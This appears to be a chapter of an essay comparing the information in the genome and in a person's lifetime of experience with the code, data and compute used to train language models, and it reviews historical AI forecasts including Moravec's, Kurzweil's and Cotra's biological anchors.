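Baum thought evolution did better than blind search because the genome describes the body so compactly. The genome has no separate plan for the blood vessels in a limb. The bones grow, the muscles attach to them, the nerves grow towards the muscles, and the vessels grow towards cells that need oxygen. A mutation that lengthens a bone therefore tends to produce a longer limb that works. Evolution can search through meaningful changes, such as an extra pair of wings on a fly, instead of random rearrangements.

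Baum expected general intelligence to be harder to build than most authors believed, because evolution had done most of the computing. He called it hopeless to simulate evolution or to write the program by hand. He warned that a system that can add knowledge too easily will memorise its examples instead of generalising. He proposed that people guide a computer as it builds programs from small modules.

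Language models overcame both obstacles. They generalise even though, by Baum's argument, they have far too many parameters to do so. Their training is also much more efficient than natural selection, because each training step calculates how to adjust every parameter, whereas a creature's survival gives one result for its whole genome. But language models also learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, an advantage that evolution did not have.

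Baum's account of language has held up better. He argued that children learn words quickly because their genes prepare them to form the concepts, so they mostly need to learn the labels. Language models start without this preparation and have needed trillions of training tokens.

### Myers's objection

Myers thought Kurzweil's calculation was wrong from the first step. A genome does nothing by itself, he argued. It works inside cells that respond to one another and to their surroundings, and the brain emerges from billions of these interactions. "The genome is not the program; it's the data", he wrote. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes, but understanding what it does requires knowing how it interacts with several other proteins, which biologists had to find out by experiment.

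Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted the first point but called the inference about complexity "profoundly problematic". Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that a seed's information can't limit a process that keeps adding more. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not reveal how much information is in the software that runs on it.

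Myers was right that a short set of rules can have very complicated results. A very simple computer, with five internal states and two symbols, can run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. The genome's length therefore doesn't limit how intricate a brain looks or how much work it takes to grow one. But anyone who has the rules can repeat the steps, so the rules are still a complete description of the result. The description gets longer only if something from outside the rules affects the result, and several things might do so in a growing brain.

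Experience is the largest. It corresponds to the software in Myers's analogy, and Kurzweil had explicitly excluded it. The analogy does show that the genome's size doesn't indicate how much a person has to learn.

Chance also adds information. Myers pointed out that every neuron of a given type is unique and that the differences matter. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that random events in development cause variation that cannot be predicted from the genome. But identical twins differ in these details and both can think, so a design does not have to specify them.

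The womb supplies essential hormones and nutrients but seems to add little information about how a brain should work, as a comment titled *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed* argues. The commenter's main exception is the machinery that reads DNA, which a child gets from the mother's egg cell.

Chemistry is the hardest case. *evolution could encode the brain in dna* compares the environment to a standard library, the ready-made code that comes with a programming language. A gene lists the amino acids in a protein, and physics folds the chain into shape, so the genome doesn't have to encode the folding. A programmer could write down the relevant laws of physics in a few pages, but simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take about 10⁴³ FLOP/s by the Future of Humanity Institute's estimate. A practical program would need shortcuts, and nobody knows how much code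 those would take. The genome therefore gives a fair idea of how short a design can be, but not of how much code a program would need to run with a practical amount of computation.

A program's length also does not show how hard the program is to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different programs of 25 megabytes, and Kurzweil's calculation does not help anyone choose among them.

### Testing the genomic bottleneck

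Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species, for example, still dig the burrows typical of their own. He also suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because the genome has room only for general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

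Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea with two artificial networks. A small "genome" network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces a larger network, which is then tested on a task without any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
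| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would get 10 percent on either task. So a short set of rules can specify a network that works almost at once. The networks began with an advantage but did not learn faster afterwards. But when the researchers reused the first layers of the photograph network to read house numbers, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy, as expected if Zador's suggestion is right.

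Later experiments on small problems suggest the same thing. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks to remember up to 40 binary digits. Using a small network to generate the connections between modules took far fewer trained parameters than learning the connections directly, and the number hardly grew as the task got longer. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups also differed in connection strength. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) presents a generator that also takes age as an input, so one short description covers a network as it grows.

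In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tried something similar with language models of 124 million parameters. They trained a model on 4 billion tokens, deleted the weakest fifth of its connections, kept only the signs of the rest and trained it again. After six rounds, a quarter of the connections remained. A new model that started with this pattern of connections and signs then learned from 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears by the age of ten. It predicted text better than an ordinary model trained on the same tokens, and much better than one with a random pattern.

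The result shows that inheritance can replace some experience, but the network inherited far more information per connection than the human genome could supply. Recording which quarter of the connections survive, and their signs, takes about 1.06 bits per original connection, or 16 megabytes in total. The human genome has only 0.00006 bits per synapse. No experiment has yet produced a capable language model from so few bits per connection.

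### The code that trains a language model

Language models also have a bottleneck, between the code that trains them and the parameters that training produces. The table compares both with the brain. The last row is based on the assumption that the complete training software is a million lines of 40 characters each.

| System | Instructions (bits) | Result (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, whole genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 |
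| Brain, Kurzweil's 25 megabytes | 2 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 20 million |
| Karpathy's microgpt | 6.4 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, core algorithm as short as microgpt | 6.4 × 10⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 400 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a million lines of code | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 80,000 |

Karpathy's published version of microgpt has only 4,192 parameters and learns to invent names from a list of 32,000 names. Changing a few settings would give it billions of parameters without making the code noticeably longer. Code length has not tracked ability over time either. According to *Microgpt.dev*, Karpathy's 2015 text-learning program was about 112 lines long, and the models of that time could not answer exam questions.

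This supports Kurzweil and Baum's main claim, that a short set of instructions can produce general ability. Language models may need even shorter instructions than Kurzweil and Baum thought. The models' core algorithm is about a thousandth the length of Baum's 80 million bits and contains almost nothing about the world, whereas the genome gives an animal many abilities at birth. The models make up for this by learning from far more experience.

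Short code can still require an enormous amount of computation. Karpathy writes of microgpt that "Everything else is just efficiency", but efficiency determines whether anyone can train a useful model. Even at ten million operations a second, which is a generous estimate, his script would need about a billion years to match GPT-3's training compute.

The code was also hard to find, though not as hard as Baum's reasoning suggests. His n⁴ formula gives 1.7 × 10¹⁹ tries for a program of 64,000 bits. Researchers tested far fewer, because they could work out why a network had failed and change it accordingly, as Turing had hoped. It still took them about six decades to go from the first trainable neural networks of the 1950s to the design that GPT-3 uses.

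## Counting what a person sees, hears and reads

Language models start from a short program and learn almost everything from data, so an estimate of what they need has to include the data. One way to get a figure is to work out how much a person takes in while growing up:

total input = waking time × rate of input

At 16 waking hours a day, a 20-year-old has been awake for about 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds. The rate at which they took in information is harder to settle, because the same conversation is about 12 bits a second when counted as words and 64,000 bits a second when counted as telephone sound.

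### One person, five totals

The speech researcher Roger Moore found very little published on how much speech people hear. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Moore (2003) estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours. He put the figure for an adult at about 2,000 hours a year, based on two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day. Together these figures give 30,000 hours by the age of 20, or 216 million words at 120 words a minute.

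Reading adds fewer words than one might expect. Someone who reads for an hour a day from the age of eight, at three words a second, reads 47 million words by the age of 20. That brings the total to about 260 million words, though a keen reader could easily double it.

The table converts these figures to bits, using six characters a word and the earlier rates for the eye.

| Where we measure | Sum | Bits by age 20 |
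|---|---|---|
| Words, at 1 bit per character | 260 million × 6 | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| The same words as a text file | 260 million × 6 × 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Speech as telephone sound | 30,000 hours × 3,600 × 64,000 | 7 × 10¹² |
| One optic nerve | 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Cone cells of one eye | 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds × 1.6 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words. That is roughly 150,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard and 40,000 times what a 20-year-old has heard and read, so 100,000 is a fair round figure for a young person. But the training text takes up only 5 × 10¹⁴ bits as a file, and one optic nerve can carry about 80 times as much in 20 years. Whether the model or the person has had more data therefore depends on whether we count words or the bits the senses can carry.

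### How many words children hear

Moore's figures for small children came from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's 1995 study, the best known on the subject. They recorded 42 American families for an hour a month over two and a half years. Children of professional parents heard 2,100 words an hour, children in working-class homes 1,200 and children in families on welfare 600. Hart and Risley converted these rates into yearly totals of 11 million, 6 million and 3 million words, assuming about 14 waking hours a day. The difference between the top and bottom groups over four years, about 30 million words, became famous as the "30-million-word gap".

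One hour a month is a small sample, and families may talk more when a researcher is in the room. Later researchers had children wear small recorders all day. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported on 329 families recorded this way. The children heard roughly 12,000 adult words a day, or 4.5 million a year, and the gap between the richest and poorest groups was about 4 million words by age four.

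In 2019 Douglas Sperry and colleagues found that the amount of talk varied widely within each social class. Hart and Risley had mostly counted the main caregiver's speech, and Sperry's team found that leaving out other relatives and overheard conversation leads to an underestimate of what children hear, particularly poor children. Other researchers replied that children learn most from speech addressed to them. They hear much less of this, and a baby gets only 20 minutes of it a day by one Dutch estimate that Moore used.

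These corrections matter a great deal for education but much less here, because the lowest and highest yearly figures differ by a factor of four, while the gap between people and language models is a factor of tens of thousands.

### Hinton's ratio

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, used a similar sum to argue about how brains learn. The remark seems to date from 1996, and Kevin Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning* quotes it. The brain's visual system has 10¹⁴ connections, Hinton said, and a person lives for only 10⁹ seconds, so

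10¹⁴ connections ÷ 10⁹ seconds = 10⁵ connections per second

If each connection takes about one bit to set, the brain has to learn 100,000 bits a second. A mother who points and says "that's a dog" supplies a few bits at most, and only now and then. Hinton concluded that "it's no use learning one bit per second" and that the information has to come from the input itself. The optic nerve can carry a thousand times the required rate.

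This is an argument for learning without labels, which are the right answers that a teacher attaches to examples. Hinton had already written in Scientific American (1992) that people learn most things without a teacher. He also explained that a network could learn by looking for short descriptions of what it is shown. For example, a picture of several ellipses might be made of a million tiny squares, each light or dark. A network could describe it square by square, but five numbers per ellipse (two for position, and one each for length, width and tilt) describe it just as well. A network that looks for the shorter description will tend to discover ellipses, although nobody has told it that they exist.

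Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, tested the idea on handwritten digits. A label for one of ten digits carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labelled images supply about 200,000 bits of labels for a network with about 1.7 million connections. The images have 784 pixels each, so together they supply 47 million bits even if each pixel is only black or white. Hinton first trained the network to model the images, then trained it on the labels. It made about 115 mistakes on 10,000 new digits, while the same network trained on labels alone made 227. Smaller networks trained without the image-modelling stage had already achieved about 160 mistakes.

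The weak point in this sum is the assumption that every connection needs its own bit. ResNet-50, the photograph-sorting network with 25 million parameters, learned from about 1.3 million labelled pictures. Each label picks out one of a thousand categories, so it carries 10 bits. That gives half a bit per parameter, yet the network still works well on new pictures. Most of the progress in image recognition for several years after 2012 came from training on labels alone.

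Hinton's rate is also hard to reconcile with Landauer's. If a person learns 100,000 bits a second but can show only 2 of them in a memory test, then either nearly all the learning goes into perception and skill, or the brain uses some 50,000 synapses for each bit it retains. Both explanations may be partly true.

The conclusion has held up better than the arithmetic. Language models learn from the input itself, because the next word in a text serves as the right answer without anyone having to supply it. At 1 bit per character, each token carries about 4 bits. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 150 bits of text per parameter.

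### The Chinchilla rule

How much text should a model of a given size have? In 1992 Hinton gave a rough answer, that larger networks typically need more examples and so take disproportionately longer to train. Thirty years later DeepMind put numbers to it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla. The researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the loss:

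L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half as much text. The best balance depends on how fast the second and third terms shrink as N and D grow.

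They turn out to shrink at nearly the same rate, with α ≈ β. In that case the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget:

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with α at about 0.35, a value of B that is 2.85 times A gives a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. A developer who doubles the parameters should therefore double the text, which quadruples the compute. Chinchilla's training budget was 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If N is the number of parameters, setting 6 × N × 20N equal to that budget gives N = 7 × 10¹⁰, which matches Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters.

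Before this, developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's 2020 rule encouraged this because it extrapolated from the early part of training runs. Other groups have since confirmed that parameters and text should grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that one of these groups found the best ratio of text to parameters is lower when the text is of higher quality. Developers also deliberately go far above 20 tokens per parameter, since a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run.

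The brain gets far fewer tokens per synapse than the rule's 20 per parameter. A 20-year-old's 260 million words are about 350 million tokens, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has nearly 300,000 synapses per token. Under the rule, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than a hundred times what Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

The two ratios differ because different things are scarce. Each parameter adds computation for every token a model reads, so it makes sense for developers to use fewer parameters and more text. A brain already has its synapses, which all work at once, but nobody can speed up the pace of its experience. By the same formula, extra parameters always help if D is fixed. Hinton described testing this in an interview with AIhub. He counted up to 10 billion eye movements in a life as training examples, which gives at least 10,000 synapses for each. The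 same ratio for 60,000 handwritten digits called for about half a billion parameters, an extremely large number for such a small task, and the network learned well.

But a large network cannot make up for missing text if it learns in the usual way. Training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 350 million makes the third term of the formula about forty times smaller, and adding parameters doesn't change that term. A brain-sized network trained like a language model on one person's words would therefore still predict text badly, so people must have some other advantage.

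The comparison also changes if we count bits instead of examples. One optic nerve could deliver about 400 bits per synapse in 20 years, more than Llama 3.1 405B received per parameter.

### Why people need so much less text

People may start with more built in. The genome holds up to 6 × 10⁹ bits, nearly four times the information in all the words a 20-year-old has met, and natural selection has shaped them over a very long time. Genes can't contain facts about France, but they could make a child attend to faces and voices or treat objects as things that persist. Kotar and Tuckute's experiment, in which a language model inherited a pattern of connections, gives some support to this idea. Inheritance explains less convincingly how people learn algebra or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

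Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued since about 2024 that the missing data is visual. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun first took the two optic nerves to carry 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By LeCun's figures, that was about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. In later talks he lowered the rate to 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text. He concluded from both estimates that text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence.

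But people blind from birth, like Sacks's patient Madeleine, can learn to talk and reason well without the optic-nerve signals that LeCun counted. He also counted repeated signals as new information, as von Neumann did. And language models have now solved research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades. Vision may explain how a child learns about objects so quickly, but it no longer seems necessary for general ability.

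Children also choose what to learn. They ask questions, pick things up and lose interest in what they already know. Choosing can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose someone has to find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. They need about ten guesses if they can choose them, but several hundred if the guesses are random. A language model doesn't choose its pretraining text, which its developers fix in advance. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, since children also learn from conversations they overhear.

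Another possibility is that the brain has a better learning rule than the one used to train neural networks. Hinton came to doubt this. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he pointed out that a chatbot with a trillion connections knows far more than a person with a hundred trillion, and suggested that the chatbot has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. But he was comparing knowledge per connection, and people learn far more per word of experience. The two may be good at different things, since people have many connections and little experience, while chatbots have fewer connections and much more experience.

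The last explanation is that the comparison is unfair, because no person knows as much as a language model. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could hold 8 × 10¹¹ bits. Landauer's formula gives a 20-year-old about 6 × 10⁸. The model read about 45,000 times as many words and could hold about 1,300 times as much:

45,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 35

So most of the gap, in orders of magnitude, might come from the range of facts. The figure of 35 is a low estimate, because the model probably doesn't fill its capacity and the person learned much of what they know from things other than words. Still, a factor of 35 or even 350 is much less puzzling than one of 45,000.

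This explanation must be incomplete. If it were complete, a model trained on only as much text as a person encounters would reason like a person but know less. Developers have trained such models, and they do not reason like people.

### Training on a child's share

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest held every year since 2023, limits its entrants to about as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that the main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, and that the contest aims both to find more efficient ways of training and to learn about children. Its conditions only partly match a child's experience. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 percent of the first edition's text was of a kind that children plausibly meet, and the rest included Wikipedia. Entrants may now go through the text ten times, and there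 is no limit on computation.

On the contest's language tests, which include picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the best entries in 2023 beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models easy text first and hard text later, as a parent might, but this mostly failed. In 2024, entries that used more computation generally did better. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track, described in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides during training.

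So a network can learn most of English grammar from the words that a child hears, without having it built in. But the contest also tests models on simple facts about objects, places and people, and the small models have scored little better than chance on these.

The organisers have added tracks that test the rival explanations. One supplied pictures with the text, and in 2024 no entry to it beat the organisers' baseline models. Another, introduced in 2025, let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that dialogue was not enough to make a small model communicative, and neither was reinforcement learning inspired by child development. These are weak tests, because a few million captioned pictures are a poor substitute for seeing and handling things. The fourth edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes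 Multilingual* (2026), extends the contest beyond English, and a separate contest for Chinese also appeared in 2026.

A more direct test of LeCun's idea uses a recording of what one child saw. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore between the ages of six months and two years, together with the words spoken at the time. That is about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. When asked to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures, the network was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored 67 percent. The result shows that ordinary learning can connect words to objects from very little of a child's experience. The test covered only 22 concepts, all things one can point at, and did not measure reasoning.

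Other researchers have kept to text and looked for better ways to use it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a model on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training it on new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. In 2025 a Stanford group asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens, somewhat less than a 20-year-old has encountered, if computation were unlimited. They used much larger networks, stronger safeguards against memorising, and the combined predictions of several models. Together, these methods matched what standard training would achieve with about five times as much text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* describes a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters.

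A fivefold gain is useful, but even if it carried over to the largest models, which nobody has shown, it would only reduce the gap from 40,000 to 8,000.

### Who expected to need trillions of words?

Nobody before 2015 seems to have estimated that general intelligence would take trillions of words, and the figures people gave were far lower. Minsky's estimate of four memories an hour came to under a million items, and the Hutter Prize uses a gigabyte of text because that is roughly a lifetime of language. Both figures rest on the assumption that a machine would learn about as efficiently as a person.

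Moore was one of the few to extrapolate from how machines actually learned. He noticed that when researchers gave a speech recogniser more recordings, the share of words it got wrong fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours. In one set of experiments, going from 8 to 140 hours cut the errors from 26.4 to 21.0 percent, about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase. Removing the other 21 points at that rate takes almost five more tenfold increases:

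140 hours × 10^(21.0/4.34) ≈ 10 million hours

Moore's first version, *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), compared this to 100 human lifetimes of speech. By 2003, a second set of experiments had given him an estimate of 600,000 to 800,000 hours. The straight line can't be exactly right, because it would eventually predict a negative number of errors, and even people make some mistakes. Moore concluded that collecting more speech was not a satisfactory route and that the field needed methods that would change the line's slope.

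Moore was right about the methods. In 2016 Microsoft used neural networks trained on about 2,000 hours of speech to match professional transcribers on one set of telephone calls. Handling many accents, subjects and noisy rooms took much more speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours, which is within Moore's lower range. At 7,200 words an hour, his full range of 600,000 to 10 million hours is about 4 to 72 billion words.

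Text collections grew faster. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained programs on up to a billion words to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the amount of text mattered more than the choice of method. At Google, Brants, Popat and colleagues trained a model on up to 2 trillion tokens in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). The model counted how often each short sequence of words occurred and used the counts to estimate which of several possible translations was most like natural text. It stored up to 300 billion sequences. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) calls it a large language model "in an important sense", since its training text was comparable in size to that of modern ones.

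In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) told their colleagues to stop looking for elegant theories of language and to learn from unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it than labelled text. Writing knowledge by hand was hopeless at that scale, since one careful project had encoded a chemistry textbook at $10,000 a page and the web had a trillion pages. They also thought that some tasks have a threshold of data. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands of pictures to choose from and well with millions.

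Halevy and colleagues came closest, though not very close. They wrote that a trillion words could support a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data." They meant tasks such as translation and speech, and never suggested that the same text might produce general intelligence. They also recommended memorising phrases over looking for general patterns, and using existing words over having the machine form its own concepts. Language models instead learn general patterns and form their own concepts. Counting "the cat slept" many times in a table of word sequences provides no information about kittens, but a neural network can represent "cat" and "kitten" in similar ways and apply what it learns about one to the other.

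A lack of text therefore did not hold Google back in 2007. Thirteen years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth as many as Brants and colleagues had used.

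## Turning requirements into dates

Computation gets cheaper every year, so anyone who has estimated how much of it a machine needs can also estimate when people will be able to afford it. The forecaster chooses a budget, works out how much computation it buys now, and counts the doublings still to come:

years to wait = log₂(amount needed ÷ amount the budget buys now) × doubling time

In 1998, for example, $1,000 bought a computer that carried out about 10⁹ instructions a second. Moravec thought matching a brain took 10¹⁴, which is 100,000 times as many, or 16.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a $1,000 computer reaches that speed 25 years later, in 2023. If it doubles every two years, the date is 2031.

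Because of the logarithm, a large error in the amount changes the date fairly little. An estimate ten times too high adds 3.3 doublings, or five to seven years. The budget matters just as much. A forecaster who expects someone to pay $10 million for the first machine gets a date 20 to 27 years earlier than one who waits for the $1,000 version. The formula dates only the hardware, so the forecaster has to decide separately whether anyone will know how to program it by then.

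### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his own forecast changed over 30 years.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent | about 2000 |
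| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec made his first forecast by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. The price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, and Intel had begun to sell a whole computer on a chip. He imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, in which researchers would evolve the algorithms on the machine as it grew. When no such project appeared, he assumed smaller budgets and forecast later dates.

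Moravec's date moved by more than 40 years mostly because he changed his mind about who would pay for the machine. The computing power he thought necessary rose only a hundredfold between the first forecast and the last. If "a few billion" means three billion dollars, the 1974 machine needed about 300 operations per second for each dollar, while the $1,000 computer needed 10¹¹. Computing therefore had to become about 300 million times cheaper, and the smaller budget accounts for a factor of three million of that.

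The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives different dates for human-level AI, listing Moravec's 1988 prediction as 2010 and his 1999 prediction as 2040. The 2010 date probably comes from his book *Mind Children*, where he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The 2040 date is for human-level robots, which he expected about a decade after the hardware.

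His price forecasts have held up well. By 2004, Moravec reports, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, so the supercomputer arrived earlier and cost less than predicted. The personal computer also arrived early. In 2017, Nvidia's $699 GTX 1080 Ti graphics card could do 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The last forecast, 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030, also looks close. Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and does 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about $1,900 for 10¹⁴. It is roughly twice as fast with the 16-bit numbers that language models use, so by that measure 10¹⁴ already cost less than $1,000, not counting the rest of the computer. A graphics card reaches these speeds only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which works for neural networks but would not have worked for most programs of the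 1990s.

Moravec's prediction for memory was much less accurate. He expected the machine to have 100 terabytes, but the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so it cannot run on that card.

The hardware dates were good, but cheap hardware did not produce capable machines. No program could make the supercomputers of 2004 think. When researchers found a method that worked, companies bought far more computation instead of waiting for the price to fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that spending on computation for machine learning had grown much faster than Moore's Law, the usual rate at which chips improve.

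### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

Ray Kurzweil has predicted since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he made separate forecasts for hardware and software. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and thought that improving scanners would give researchers working models of all its regions by the mid-2020s.

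Neither step went as planned. In 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3080 did 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $699, so 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have cost about $230,000, more than 200 times Kurzweil's price. Language models also did not come from brain scans. Yet Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far more reasonable now than it did to most people in 1999. One reason is that, although his price was too low, his estimate of the computation needed was too high, since Kimi K3 needs less than 10¹² FLOP/s to write at talking speed.

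Kurzweil has had a $20,000 bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor since 2002. The rules require two-hour interviews, a much harder test than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed for human.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, formed his forecast after reading Kurzweil's book around 2001. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving it unchanged, with an average date of 2028 for human-level AI and 2025 as the most likely single year. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had assumed that if computation and data both grew exponentially, algorithms that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them.

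This is a much better description of what happened than Kurzweil's. It predicts a property of the algorithm, though not the algorithm itself, and language models have that property. It also makes the date of the software depend on that of the hardware, which gives a reason to extrapolate computing power.

### The Biological Anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computation it takes to run a mind, and the fullest later version of the method, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimates how much it takes to train one. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. TAI stands for transformative AI, which the report defines as AI that would raise economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

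Cotra did not know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used six and gave each a probability. The amounts are medians of very wide distributions and assume the training methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
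| Genome | a model has one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | training repeats all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

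The three horizon anchors share one calculation. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the brain's speed and allowed ten times as much for a machine. At the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, such a machine would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the scaling trends known in 2020 implied roughly 2.2 × 10¹³ training examples. The horizon is how long the model must act before it finds out whether it did well. For a horizon of 32 seconds,

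10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 32 seconds × 2.2 × 10¹³ examples = 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

which is close to the table's 10³¹. If each example lasts a year, the total is about a million times larger. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A word-predicting model gets feedback at once, but she thought that learning a new skill efficiently might itself be something a model can only practise over long periods, because evolution had selected for it over whole lifetimes.

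The evolution anchor comes from worms. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm that does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, in a population of 10²¹:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A 2026 retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, 10,000 times the report's figure. With either figure, the anchor is a very loose upper limit. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took 10²³ FLOP to train, as much computation as these worms perform in a hundredth of a second.

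Cotra doubted the genome anchor partly because mice have about as much DNA as people. If the genome's size determined the cost of training, a model that could learn new video games as a person does would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had trained one.

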